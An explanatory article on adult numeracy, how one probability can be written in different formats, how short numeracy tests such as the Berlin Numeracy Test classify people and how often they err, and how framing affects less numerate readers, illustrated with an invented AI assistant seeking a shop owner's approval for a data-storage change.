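# Numeracy differences and adapting probability formats to individual decision-makers

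## What numeracy is and how one probability can be written in many ways

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers. The numbers people need to judge risks are mostly probabilities, percentages and proportions, and adults differ greatly in how well they handle them. The same probability can also be shown in different ways, called probability formats. A leaflet might give the chance of a side effect as 5%, as 1 in 20, or as a drawing of twenty people with one coloured in. Psychologists and health researchers have run many experiments on which formats people understand and who benefits from which.

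Most of those experiments concern patients and medical choices. A similar problem arises when an AI system has to ask the person it acts for, its principal, for approval before it does something risky. If the principal misreads the risk, their approval means little. Unlike a printed leaflet, software can write the same risk differently for different readers. Format adaptation means choosing the format based on what one knows or guesses about the individual reader, without changing the facts. Whether it is worth doing depends on how much numeracy varies between people and how much a change of format changes what they understand.

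### Numeracy and neighbouring skills

Definitions of numeracy vary in breadth. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013), a primer for people who write decision aids for patients, defines it as the ability to understand and apply mathematical concepts. The definition in the OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* covers all the mathematical demands of adult life, which would include working out how many cans of paint to buy. Objective numeracy is a person's score on problems with right and wrong answers. Subjective numeracy is their own rating of their skill with numbers and how much they like using them. *Understanding Health Risk Comprehension* (Rolison, Morsanyi and Peters, 2020) measured objective numeracy with a 14-item test and subjective numeracy with a self-report scale. "Numeracy" on its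 own usually means objective numeracy.

Numeracy overlaps only partly with general intelligence. Trevena and colleagues describe it as "relatively distinct" from intelligence and from working memory. *The effects of numeracy and presentation format on judgments of contingency* summarises earlier research in which numeracy accounted for differences between people that education and general intelligence did not explain. So two people with the same schooling and intelligence score may still read a risk figure differently, and a numeracy test would predict some of that difference.

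Graph literacy, the ability to read information from charts and diagrams, is a separate skill. Mirta Galesic and Rocio Garcia-Retamero built a scale to measure it, and scores predict who benefits from seeing information in a picture. Someone who is poor with numbers may be good with graphs or poor with both. Trevena and colleagues note that people who lack graph literacy may do better with plain numbers.

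Mathematical training is the easiest of these to confuse with numeracy, because schools teach and certify it. Instruction and practice raise numeracy, but a degree is a weak guide to whether someone can read a probability. Schleicher and Scarpetta (2024) report in *Survey of Adult Skills 2023 Insights and Interpretations* that in every country surveyed, the top quarter of high-school graduates outscored the bottom quarter of university graduates in numeracy.

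Numeracy is also narrower than good judgment about risk. *Numerate people are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting* distinguishes it from risk literacy, the ability to evaluate and understand risk, which on some accounts includes telling correlation from causation. A reader can understand that a risk falls from 3% to 2% without asking where the two figures came from.

### How common low numeracy is

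The broadest international figures come from the Survey of Adult Skills, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, runs about once a decade. The latest round covered about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies, with interviews in 2022 and 2023 and results published in December 2024. The survey scores numeracy from 0 to 500 and divides the scale into six levels. People below Level 1 (under 176 points) can add and subtract small numbers. People at Level 1 (176 to 225 points) have a sense of decimals and of common fractions and percentages, and can solve one- or two-step problems if the text is short and has few distractions.

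On average across the participating OECD countries, 25% of adults scored at or below Level 1 in numeracy (16% at Level 1 and 9% below it), according to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*. The share ranged from 10% in Japan to 56% in Chile. The *Survey of Adult Skills 2023 PIAAC National Report for England* puts England's share at 21%. In the United States it was 34%, up from 29% in 2017, according to the National Center for Education Statistics' *U.S. Adults Score on Par With International Average in Literacy Skills* (2024).

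The OECD (2024) reported that average numeracy rose in eight countries over the decade, but in most countries the scores of the lowest-scoring tenth of adults fell while those of the highest-scoring tenth rose. People who write for the general public therefore have readers whose numeracy varies more than it did ten years ago.

The survey stops at age 65, and numeracy tends to decline with age, so these figures leave out many of the people who face the most medical decisions. They also include some adults who did not complete the test. Some of them faced a language barrier and gave only a short doorstep interview, and statisticians estimated their scores from their background characteristics. Others answered the background questionnaire but not the test. The OECD attributes about 3 percentage points of the 31% who were low in literacy *or* numeracy to adults who did not complete the test.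 That 31% is a broader group than the 25% who were low in numeracy.

A bigger limitation is that the survey covers adult mathematics in general, so it doesn't show that a quarter of adults would misread a given probability. Some of them would understand "2%" easily, and some people well above Level 1 may have trouble with a rate. The plain-language summary by Schleicher and Scarpetta lists calculating and understanding rates and ratios only at Levels 4 and 5, which about 14% of adults reach. But the OECD credits people at Levels 2 and 3 with proportional reasoning, so the levels don't sharply divide people by their ability to work with rates and ratios.

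### One risk in eight forms

In an invented example, an AI assistant that looks after a shop owner's business software asks her to approve a change to the way it stores her order records. The change would reduce the chance of losing the records in any one year from 3% to 2%, and both estimates are correct. It also costs money, so she has to weigh the expense against the lower risk. The table shows eight ways the assistant could present this choice to her.

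| Format | Now | After the change | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 3% | 2% | 3 ÷ 100 = 0.03; 2 ÷ 100 = 0.02 |
| Rate with a fixed denominator | 30 in 1,000 | 20 in 1,000 | 0.03 × 1,000; 0.02 × 1,000 |
| 1-in-X format | 1 in 33 | 1 in 50 | 1 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 33.3; 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 |
| Percentage safe | 97% | 98% | 100 − 3; 100 − 2 |
| Relative difference | | "a third lower" | (3 − 2) ÷ 3 |
| Absolute difference | | "one percentage point lower" | 3 − 2 |
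| Icon array | 3 marked squares in 100 | 2 marked squares in 100 | one square for each 1% |
| Word | "unlikely" | "unlikely" | none |

An icon array is a grid of small symbols in which the affected cases stand out among all the cases. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a medical article, describes the typical version as 100 human figures with some of them highlighted. For the shop owner the symbols could be squares, each standing for one shop like hers over one year, with the present risk on the left and the risk after the change on the right:

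```
■■■□□□□□□□     ■■□□□□□□□□
□□□□□□□□□□     □□□□□□□□□□
□□□□□□□□□□     □□□□□□□□□□
□□□□□□□□□□     □□□□□□□□□□
□□□□□□□□□□     □□□□□□□□□□
□□□□□□□□□□     □□□□□□□□□□
□□□□□□□□□□     □□□□□□□□□□
□□□□□□□□□□     □□□□□□□□□□
□□□□□□□□□□     □□□□□□□□□□
□□□□□□□□□□     □□□□□□□□□□
```

The percentages, the rates, the safe percentages and the icon array carry the same information, and a reader who can do the arithmetic can convert any of them to any other. The 1-in-X format is slightly off, since 1 in 33 is 3.03% rather than 3%. Its number also rises, from 33 to 50, as the risk falls.

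Each of the two differences, however, leaves out information. "A third lower" describes a fall from 3% to 2%, but also one from 30% to 20% or from three in a million to two in a million. "One percentage point lower" would also describe a fall from 50% to 49%. Together, the two differences determine both risks, since one percentage point is a third of the starting risk only if that risk is 3%. With just one of them, the shop owner can't tell how likely she is to lose her records. Shortening "one percentage point lower" to "1% lower" also makes it ambiguous, because "1% lower" could mean a fall from 3% to 2.97%.

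The relative difference looks much smaller when the figures describe safety instead of loss. The chance of losing the records falls by a third, from 3% to 2%, while the chance of keeping them rises from 97% to 98%, a relative increase of about 1%. Both statements are correct. Researchers call it a framing effect when people judge or choose differently depending on whether the same facts are described as gains or losses.

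Medicine has another format for differences, the number needed to treat, which is 1 divided by the absolute difference. Here that is 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100. If 100 shops made the change, on average one fewer would lose records in a given year.

### What a bare number leaves open

The phrase "a 3% chance" leaves out what the 3% is a percentage of. Trevena and colleagues give the case of a doctor who tells patients starting on the antidepressant fluoxetine that there is a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. The doctor means that 30 to 50 of every 100 patients who take the drug will have a problem, but some patients think that things will go wrong in 30% of their own sexual encounters. The shop owner could similarly conclude that 3% of her orders go missing every year, when the figure means that 3 of every 100 such shops lose their records altogether, though this is an inference from the medical case.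 Naming the group and the period prevents this mistake in either format, as in "each year, 30 in 1,000 shops like yours lose their order records" or "each year, 3% of shops like yours lose their order records".

The choice of period also changes the size of the numbers. If each year's risk is independent of earlier years, the chance of at least one loss in ten years is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, without the change, and 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, with it. The assistant could truthfully show her 3% and 2% for one year, or 26% and 18% for ten.

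A rate such as 30 in 1,000 is sometimes called a natural frequency, and *Beyond Fracture Probability* uses the term for any statement of the form "X out of 100 people like you". Trevena and colleagues reserve it for linked counts from one group that let a reader work out a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. In their example, 30 of every 10,000 people have colorectal cancer. A screening test is positive for 15 of those 30 and for 300 of the 9,970 without the disease, so 15 of the 315 people with a positive result have cancer, or just under 5%. The narrower sense is the useful one because it separates tasks that require working out a conditional probability from those that don't. The shop owner only has to compare two simple probabilities.

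"Unlikely" leaves out the most information. It doesn't say how large the probability is, and people may not agree on the size it suggests. For that reason, *Words and numbers* had medical and journalism students place this word and others like it on a scale from 0 to 10. A worse problem for the shop owner is that a loss is unlikely at both 3% and 2%, so the word doesn't show the benefit she would be paying for.

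### The comprehension gap

*Graphical Depiction of Statistical Information Improves Gambling-Related Judgments* states that, ideally, the way a number appears on the page should not affect the decisions people base on it. That would hold if every reader could convert each format into the others, but many cannot. Trevena and colleagues cite a US national survey in which about a quarter of people could not identify the largest risk among 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Some 30% could not convert 20 in 100 to a percentage, and about 75% could not convert 1 in 1,000. For these readers, the rows of the table are not interchangeable, because they will miss information that a format does not state directly.

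To see whether a format helps such readers in particular, researchers need to compare them with other readers. Suppose they show the shop owner's choice to a high-numeracy group and a low-numeracy group, and ask which option has the lower chance of loss. In each group, some people see the 1-in-X format and the rest see the rate with a fixed denominator. The figures in this example are invented.

| Share who answer correctly | 1 in 33 and 1 in 50 | 30 and 20 in 1,000 |
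|---|---|---|
| High numeracy | 80% | 90% |
| Low numeracy | 50% | 60% |
| Comprehension gap | 30 points | 30 points |

The comprehension gap for a given format is the percentage of high-numeracy people who answer correctly minus the percentage of low-numeracy people who do. The gap is 80 − 50 = 30 points with the 1-in-X format and 90 − 60 = 30 points with the rate. The rate raises correct answers by 10 points in both groups, so the gap stays the same. For it to shrink, the low-numeracy group would have to gain more than the high-numeracy group.

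"People with low numeracy understood format B better" and "format B reduced the difference between people" are separate claims, and an experiment can support one without the other. A small gap between the high- and low-numeracy groups may only mean that both did badly. A format so confusing that both groups scored 50% would leave no gap. And if the high-numeracy group already scores 98%, it has almost no room to improve, so any format that helps people with low numeracy will narrow the gap and seem especially suited to them.

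The gap stayed the same only in percentage points. In relative terms, the high-numeracy group halved its errors, from 20% to 10%, while the low-numeracy group cut its errors by only a fifth, from 50% to 40%. On either measure, the rate with a fixed denominator is the better format for both groups in this invented example, so the assistant would not need to guess the shop owner's numeracy.

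## How numeracy is measured and how often a short test is wrong

Researchers who compare people of high and low numeracy usually sort them into groups with a few maths problems, because time in an experiment is short. This is often good enough for comparing the averages of large groups, even if many individuals are put in the wrong group. An AI assistant choosing a format for the shop owner has only one person to sort, so the error rate of a short test matters more than it does in an experiment.

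### Three questions, then eleven

Dieckmann (2008), in *Numeracy*, reviewed the early scales. In one of the first, from 1995, Black and colleagues mainly asked people how often a fair coin would come up heads in 1,000 tosses. They counted someone as numerate if that answer was right and the person's other answers about probability were consistent. For instance, the person had to rate the chance of getting a disease as higher than the chance of getting it and dying of it.

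Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues used a coin question again in 1997, in a study of how numeracy affects understanding of mammography screening. They added two questions, one on converting a percentage to a proportion and one on converting a proportion to a percentage. In the second, the chance of winning a car in a lottery is 1 in 1,000, and people have to give the percentage of winning tickets (0.1%).

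The three questions take about a minute, but many people get them all right. In *Measuring Risk Literacy*, Cokely, Galesic and colleagues (2012) gave them to 300 people in Berlin, mostly current or former university students, who averaged 2.4 out of 3. Everyone in the top half had full marks, so their scores did not show who was more numerate. Of 250 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, 42% had full marks.

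Lipkus, Samsa and Rimer added eight questions in 2001, bringing the test to eleven. Most of the new ones are about health. In one, people pick the biggest risk of getting a disease from 1%, 10% and 5%. In another, they work out how many people out of 100, and then out of 1,000, would get a disease if the chance of getting it is 10%. The researchers tested 463 well-educated adults aged 40 or over in North Carolina, and 20% failed the questions about the size of a risk.

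The longer scale is still too easy for many of the people researchers study. The Berlin group averaged 9.7 out of 11, and nobody scored below 5. Their median score was 10, so a researcher who split them into a "high" and a "low" half would separate many of them by a single question. In a British sample of doctors in training, the average was 95% and almost two thirds got everything right. Experiments that used this scale on students may therefore have compared students who were very good with numbers to students who were fairly good, and a small comprehension gap between those groups is weak evidence about people who struggle with percentages.

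### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Weller, Dieckmann and colleagues published an eight-question scale in 2013 that they built with the Rasch model. This is a formula for the probability that a particular person answers a particular question correctly. It places the person's ability and the question's difficulty on the same scale, and only the distance between them matters:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

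If a person's ability equals the question's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the probability of a correct answer is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%. The probability rises to 73% when ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two units above, and falls to 27% at one unit below and 12% at two units below.

The formula also shows why researchers learn so little about able people from easy questions. Suppose two people's abilities are one unit apart. On a question whose difficulty lies halfway between them, the stronger has a 62% chance of answering correctly and the weaker a 38% chance. On a question three units below the weaker person's ability, their chances are 98% and 95%. Both will almost certainly get the easier question right, so it does little to show which of them is more able.

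Weller's scale reuses older questions, including some from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Silverstein, Bjälkebring and colleagues (2023), in *The numeric understanding measures*, gave the scale to 600 Mechanical Turk workers, who averaged 5.3 out of 8, or 66% correct. Scores therefore lean towards the top, though less than on the eleven questions in Berlin, where a very different group got 88% correct. Silverstein and colleagues also object that the puzzles have become famous. Someone who has seen the bat-and-ball puzzle before may answer it correctly from memory.

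### The Berlin Numeracy Test

Cokely and colleagues wanted a test that would distinguish levels of numeracy among educated people. They started with 28 questions, including all the older ones, and gave them to the 300 people in Berlin. Software then searched for a small set of questions that would put each person in the same quartile (quarter of the ranking) as all 28 did, and the final test has four questions.

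The first question is about a town of 1,000 people. The choir has 500 members, of whom 100 are men, and 300 of the 500 people outside the choir are men. What is the probability that a randomly chosen man sings in the choir? There are 100 + 300 = 400 men, and 100 of them are in the choir, so the answer is 100 ÷ 400, or 25%. Someone who divides by the 500 choir members instead gets 20%, which is the probability that a choir member is a man.

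Two of the other questions are about dice. A five-sided die shows an odd number in three cases out of five, so 50 throws should give 30 odd numbers. A loaded six-sided die shows a six twice as often as each other number, so the probability of a six is 2/7, and 70 throws should give 20 sixes. In the hardest question, 20% of the mushrooms in a forest are red, and 20% of the red ones and 5% of the rest are poisonous. People have to find the probability that a poisonous mushroom is red. The calculation is quick with natural frequencies. Of 100 mushrooms, 20 are red, and 4 of those are poisonous. Another 4 of the remaining 80 are poisonous, so 4 of the 8 poisonous mushrooms are red, or 50%.

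On paper, everyone answers all four questions. The computer version is adaptive, meaning that each answer determines the next question, and people see only two or three:

```
Choir
├── wrong → Five-sided die
│           ├── wrong → bottom quartile
│           └── right → second quartile
└── right → Loaded die
            ├── right → top quartile
            └── wrong → Mushrooms
                        ├── wrong → third quartile
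                        └── right → top quartile
```

The choir question splits people into a lower and an upper half, and the later questions divide each half again. Lawrence's *Berlin Numeracy Test* implements the same sequence of questions as a short program for online experiments. The adaptive version takes under three minutes, compared with about four and a half for the eleven-question scale.

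The design gives each question on a person's route about a 50% chance of a correct answer. If the chance were exactly 50%, a quarter of people would end in each of the two lower quartiles, 12.5% in the third and 37.5% in the top one, because two routes lead to the top. Among 2,379 students in 14 countries, the shares from the lowest quartile to the highest were 23%, 28%, 18% and 31%. Cokely and colleagues suggest that the large top group partly reflects the elite universities in the sample, but the branching alone would also make that group larger.

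Scores on the Berlin test varied widely by place across 21 studies with 5,336 people in 15 countries. At Tsinghua University in China, 75% of students scored in the top quartile. At the University of Granada in Spain, 4% scored in the top quartile and 48% in the bottom one. Among 1,612 Mechanical Turk workers, 49% were in the bottom quartile. The quartiles rank a person against the educated people for whom the test was designed, so half of a less selective group can end up in the lowest category, where the test doesn't distinguish between them. Silverstein and colleagues, who were building a rival test, report that the Berlin test barely separates people below about the 58th percentile.

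Using both tests can remedy this. In a further sample of 206 Mechanical Turk workers, scores on the three questions from 1997 bunched towards the top and scores on the Berlin test towards the bottom. When Cokely and colleagues added the two scores, the bunching disappeared. Both tests together took less than four minutes.

### What the scores predict

The Berlin group also answered five questions about everyday risks. One was about the meaning of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow (it will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow). In another, people read that a toothpaste halves the occurrence of gum inflammation and had to pick the fact that would best help them judge the benefit. The correct answer was the risk of inflammation without the toothpaste. The shop owner would need the same kind of fact to make sense of "a third lower".

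| | Schwartz, 3 questions | Lipkus, 11 questions | Berlin, adaptive | Berlin, on paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday-risk questions correct, bottom quartile | 72% | 68% | 68% | 66% |
| Everyday-risk questions correct, top quartile | 78% | 78% | 84% | 84% |
| Correlation with everyday-risk score | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Correlation squared | 4% | 4% | 8% | 12% |

Measured by squared correlation, the Berlin test accounted for at least twice as much of the variation in people's everyday-risk scores as the older scales did. Once the researchers included it in the analysis, the older scales added nothing. The Berlin test also kept some predictive power after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence, measured with Raven's matrices (a pattern-completion test), and, in a separate analysis, for the Cognitive Reflection Test. The older scales lost some of their predictive power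 after the control for fluid intelligence and nearly all of it after the control for the Cognitive Reflection Test.

But 12% is still a small share. On the adaptive version, the top quartile got 84% of the everyday-risk questions right and the bottom quartile 68%, so most people in the bottom quartile understood most of the statements. Knowing only the shop owner's quartile would help a designer a little in predicting whether she would understand a given sentence, but the designer would often be wrong. The quartile also wouldn't show what she finds hard. Cokely and colleagues point out that the test doesn't distinguish trouble with probability from trouble with multiplication, and readers with these two problems might need different help.

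The subject matter of the questions seems to make less difference. Some professionals might prefer problems from their own field, so the researchers rewrote the choir question, replacing choir membership with a genetic mutation. People answered the new version correctly 56% of the time and the original 60% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If that holds for other subjects, an assistant would not need a special numeracy test for shop owners.

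### Four questions out of thirteen

Silverstein and colleagues wanted a test that would work for weak and strong readers alike and whose answers people could not look up. They wrote or adapted 84 questions and gave half of them to 264 Mechanical Turk workers and the other half to 226. They dropped 18 questions that did not fit their model, which adds one number to the Rasch formula:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

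The number *a* is the question's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. A question with a high value better separates people just above its difficulty from people just below it. The Rasch model is the special case where every question has the same discrimination. Schapira, McGinley and colleagues (2012) used the same two-number model for a 20-question test of health numeracy, with answers from 1,000 people.

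The adaptive scale sorts people into nine levels by giving each person four of its 13 questions. Everyone starts with a question about a five-sided die, as in the Berlin test but with 150 throws. A wrong answer leads to easier questions and a right answer to harder ones. The easiest questions include calculating 74% of 100 people and doubling a 7% risk. Someone at about the 14th percentile of numeracy has an even chance of correctly converting 60 out of 300 to a percentage.

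One of the hardest test questions states a 60% chance of catching a cold in one year and has people work out the chance over two years. According to Silverstein and colleagues, a person needs to be at about the 99th percentile in numeracy to have a 50% chance of answering correctly. Converting the shop owner's yearly risk into a ten-year risk takes the same calculation, so if she wants the ten-year figure, the assistant should work it out for her, whatever her test score.

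The fixed scale has four questions that everyone answers. In the easiest, respondents compare four quarts of milk at $2.50 each with a gallon (also four quarts) at $8, and give the price per quart of the better buy. The hardest resembles the Berlin mushroom question but is about snakes. When 600 new Mechanical Turk workers took both scales, they averaged 1.84 out of 4 on the fixed scale and 4.7 on the adaptive scale, which has nine levels, so scores centred near the middle of both.

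The adaptive scale should cover people from the 0.5th to the 98.6th percentile in populations like this one, but it has a gap between roughly the 80th and 97th percentiles, where the researchers had no suitable questions. The researchers keep the correct answers private to slow their spread online.

A simulation of 5,000 test-takers with known abilities tested the scales' accuracy. The adaptive scale's estimates correlated 0.85 with those abilities, and the fixed scale's 0.80. Noise therefore made up about 28% of the variation in the adaptive scale's scores and 36% in the fixed scale's (one minus the squared correlation). The simulated test-takers behaved exactly as the model predicts, but real people get bored and misread questions, so the scales are probably somewhat less accurate for them.

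### How often a short test puts someone in the wrong group

Cokely and colleagues imagine patients in a waiting room answering a couple of questions on a tablet, so that staff know at what level to discuss the risks. The Rasch model gives a rough estimate of how many patients such a test would misjudge. Suppose the test has only one question. Half the patients have high numeracy, one unit above the question's difficulty, and half have low numeracy, one unit below. The test classifies everyone who answers correctly as having high numeracy.

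The high group answers correctly 73% of the time and the low group 27% of the time. The tablet therefore misclassifies 27% of patients in each group, and so 27% overall, compared with 50% if patients were classified by coin toss.

Asking more questions reduces errors, but slowly. With three questions of the same difficulty and a majority rule, the tablet misclassifies a patient who gives two or three misleading answers. The probability of this is 3 × 0.27² × 0.73 + 0.27³, or about 18%, compared with 27% for one question.

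| Questions of equal difficulty | Patients in the wrong group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 7 | 9% |

This assumes that, for a person of given ability, each answer is independent of the others. A test whose three questions all depend on the same trick would be less accurate.

If one group is larger, more of the errors also fall in that group. Suppose only 25 of 100 patients have low numeracy. With one question, about 18 of those 25 answer wrongly, and so do about 20 of the 75 with high numeracy. The tablet would then flag 38 patients as low, and more than half of them would have high numeracy, even though the overall error rate is still 27%. With three questions, about 39% of the flagged patients would still have high numeracy.

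A question of the wrong difficulty also increases errors. If the question is one unit easier, the high group is two units above it and the low group is level with it. The tablet then misclassifies 12% of the high group and half of the low group, or 31% of all patients when the groups are equal in size. Most of these errors are people with low numeracy who are classified as high, and a test with a low ceiling would make the same error.

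Real questions can separate people by ability better than the basic formula assumes. The opening question of Silverstein and colleagues' adaptive scale has average difficulty and a discrimination of 2.17. A person one standard deviation above average in ability gets it right about 90% of the time, and a person one below about 10%. But most people are closer to average, and someone half a standard deviation below still has a 25% chance of answering correctly. If ability follows a bell curve, classifying people by this one question would put about 21% of them on the wrong side of the average. Many of them are near the dividing line, so the error may do them little harm. How much harm a wrong guess does depends on which formats are available, and the same is true of guesses that an AI system makes from conversation.

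Cokely and colleagues report a much better figure for the Berlin test, which misclassified fewer than 10% of people and rarely by more than one quartile. However, they compared each person's result with their quartile on a set of 28 questions that included the short test's own. People answered each question only once, so a careless slip on the choir question affected both scores. The figure therefore shows how well a few questions stand in for a long test on the same day. The share of people whose underlying ability the test misjudges could be considerably higher.

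Other evidence on consistency is mixed. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly people's answers to different questions on a test are related, was 0.59 for the Berlin test on paper and a little lower for the two older scales. Researchers usually hope for at least 0.7, though very short tests seldom reach it. When 13 people at Michigan Technological University took the Berlin test twice, five days apart, their scores correlated highly (0.91), but the sample was small and some may have remembered their answers. Test anxiety also seems to lower scores slightly on most versions (correlations of −0.09 to −0.16).

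### Asking people to rate themselves

Instead of giving people maths problems, a researcher can ask them how good they are with numbers. Fagerlin, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues published the Subjective Numeracy Scale in 2007. It has eight questions, each answered on a six-point scale. Four are about skill, such as "How good are you at working with fractions?", and four are about preference, such as how often the person finds numerical information useful. The score is the average of the eight answers.

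Dieckmann says its main advantages are that it takes less time and is less stressful. People don't have to solve anything, and no answer is wrong, which presumably explains much of the difference in stress. However, the objective tests may not be as unpleasant as researchers fear. After their first test, the 600 workers rated how tedious, stressful and negative the experience was from 1 to 7, with higher scores being worse. The averages for the four tests ran from 3.5 to 3.8, close to neutral. These people had chosen to do paid studies online, and patients or customers who had not expected a maths problem might mind more.

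Self-ratings of numeracy correlate only modestly with objective scores. In the same group, Silverstein and colleagues found correlations ranging from 0.34 with the Berlin test to 0.44 with their own adaptive scale. The skill questions correlated more strongly with the objective tests than the preference questions did (0.23 to 0.31).

These correlations are easier to judge as the share of people who score in the upper half on one measure and the lower half on the other. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of *r*, that share is arccos(*r*) ÷ π. It is about 35% for self-ratings and the adaptive scale, and about 39% for self-ratings and the Berlin test. Two unrelated scores would give 50%. Objective tests also place people in different halves quite often. The Berlin test and Weller's scale correlated 0.60, which gives about 30%. All these percentages are rough because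 real scores take only a few values and so don't form a smooth curve.

People also tend to rate their own skill fairly high. The 600 workers rated theirs at 4.4 out of 6 on average, yet only 51% chose the right meaning of the rain forecast from three options. Just 26% chose the right fact about the toothpaste from six options, where guessing would have given 17%.

Silverstein and colleagues conclude from earlier research that the subjective scale mostly reflects people's motivation to use numbers and can't replace a test of ability. Motivation can still matter on its own. In a study by Miron-Shatz and colleagues, subjective numeracy influenced how much people would pay for a genetic test, but objective numeracy did not. If the shop owner said that she liked numbers, the assistant would have some reason to expect her to read a table of percentages, but little reason to expect her to read it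 correctly.

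## How people with low numeracy respond to framing and feeling

If the assistant tells the shop owner that her records have a 97% chance of surviving the year, she can subtract to get a 3% chance of losing them, and then judge by both descriptions. A reader who doesn't make that conversion judges only by the description on the screen, and "97% safe" feels better than "3% lost". Psychologists call this good or bad feeling affect, and many think it guides the judgments of less numerate people more than those of highly numerate people.

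Much of the evidence starts from four studies in *Numeracy and decision making* (Peters, Västfjäll and colleagues, 2006). In three of them, the wording or appearance of the numbers influenced less numerate people more. In the fourth, highly numerate people erred, apparently because of the feelings they had when comparing numbers.

### The four studies

Peters and Levin (2008), in *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, describe a study in which people saw the exam scores of five psychology students and rated each student's performance from −3 (very poor) to +3 (very good). Some people saw the percentage correct and others saw the percentage incorrect, so a student called Emily had either 74% correct or 26% incorrect. People gave higher ratings when they saw the percentage correct, and the difference was larger among the less numerate. Researchers call this attribute framing because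 only the description of a single attribute changes and nobody has to choose between risks.

The next study compared a percentage with a rate. Slides by one of the researchers, Peters, in *Numeracy and risk perception*, give the wording. People read about James Jones, a patient whom a mental health facility was considering for discharge. A psychologist had estimated that of every 100 patients like him, either "10%" or "10" would commit an act of violence in the first several months. People then rated the risk he posed to others. The slides plot the average ratings on an axis from 1 to 5:

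| | "10%" | "10" of every 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Less numerate | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Highly numerate | 3.9 | 3.8 |

The highly numerate gave almost the same rating either way. The less numerate saw much less risk in the percentage, possibly because "10%" doesn't bring violent people to mind the way "10 patients" does. A 10% risk has no correct rating, so the study doesn't show that the rate made anyone more accurate. The sample was also small. The statistics on the slides imply 46 people, or about a dozen for each figure in the table.

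In the third study, participants chose between two bowls of jelly beans and could win a prize by drawing a coloured bean. In the standard version of this task, the small bowl has 1 coloured bean among 10, and the large bowl has 9 among 100. The small bowl offers a better chance of winning (10% versus 9%), but nine winning beans look more promising than one. Psychologists call this pull towards the larger count "ratio bias", and Peters and colleagues found it more often in less numerate people.

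In the fourth study, people rated the attractiveness of a bet. Chesney, Shoots-Reinhard and Peters (2021) used the same task and reported its wording in *The Causal Impact of Objective Numeracy on Judgments*. One group read that they had 7 chances out of 36 to win $9 and 29 chances out of 36 to win nothing. Another group read that they had the same chances to win $9, but 29 chances out of 36 to lose 5 cents. The first bet is worth 7/36 × $9 = $1.75 on average. The possible loss lowers the average by 29/36 × $0.05, or about 4 cents, to $1.71.

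The second bet is therefore slightly worse, yet in a 2006 study highly numerate people found it more attractive than the first. The researchers argued that it is hard to judge whether $9 on its own is a lot to win. It looks large beside a possible loss of 5 cents, however, and making that comparison gives people a good feeling about the bet. Less numerate people compare the two amounts less readily, so they get less of that feeling. Peters and colleagues concluded that highly numerate people tend to draw stronger or more precise feelings from numbers, which usually helps them but can lead to worse decisions.

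Each person rated only one bet, so the mistake shows up only when one compares the two groups' average ratings. The mistake does not seem to come from inexperience. Peters, Fennema and Tiede (2018), in *The loss‐bet paradox*, tested accountants, actuaries and two samples of the wider public, and again found that highly numerate people were more likely to rate the inferior bet as superior.

### The replication

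The best check on these results is Zhu and Feldman's registered report, which repeated all four studies with 860 American Mechanical Turk workers. Reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected any data. Each person did all four tasks online and then took the numeracy tests. The main analysis split people at the median numeracy score, as the original had done, and a further analysis used the full range of scores.

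| Task | Result in 2006 | Replication, two numeracy groups | Replication, full range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam scores | Stronger framing effect in the less numerate | Held (ηp² = 0.01) | Held |
| Risk of violence | Less numerate saw less risk in "10%" than in "10 of every 100" | No support (ηp² = 0.00) | Held |
| Jelly beans | Less numerate more often chose the worse bowl | Held (V = 0.17) | Held |
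| Bet with a small loss | Highly numerate found the worse bet more attractive | Held (ηp² = 0.02) | Held |

Partial eta squared (ηp²) is the share of the variation in people's ratings that an effect explains, leaving aside what the other effects explain. Here, a value of 0.01 corresponds to a difference between two framing effects of about 4 × √(0.01 ÷ 0.99), or 0.4 standard deviations of the ratings, if the groups are equal in size. For the bet, the same calculation gives nearly 0.6. Cramér's V measures the association between two categorical variables, from 0 to 1. If between 20% and 50% of all participants chose the worse bowl, a V of 0.17 means that the less numerate chose it about 14 to 17 percentage points more often than the highly numerate. The groups do differ, but they overlap a great deal.

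In the violence task, the effect appeared only when the analysis used the full range of numeracy scores, not when it split people at the median. This may be because a median split discards information by treating someone just above the median like the best scorer. If scores follow a bell curve, the split loses about as much precision as discarding 36% of the participants. In *Assessing the replicability of specific links between numeracy and decision-making*, the editor's assessment of the replication, Chambers (2023) calls the replication broadly successful but this result inconclusive. FORRT's *Numeracy and Decision Making*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the overall outcome as "mixed". The claim that less numerate people see less risk in a percentage than in a rate therefore has the weakest support of the four, though it bears most directly on the choice of a probability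 format.

Two other attempts were less successful. Chesney and colleagues included the exam and bet tasks in an experiment with several hundred people and found neither of the expected links with numeracy. Sobków, Jurewicz and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Numeracy in Judgment and Decision Making*, tested eleven numeracy effects on 209 Polish speakers. Numeracy did not significantly change the size of the framing effect or the ratings of the bets, although in an exploratory analysis more numerate people preferred the bet with the loss.

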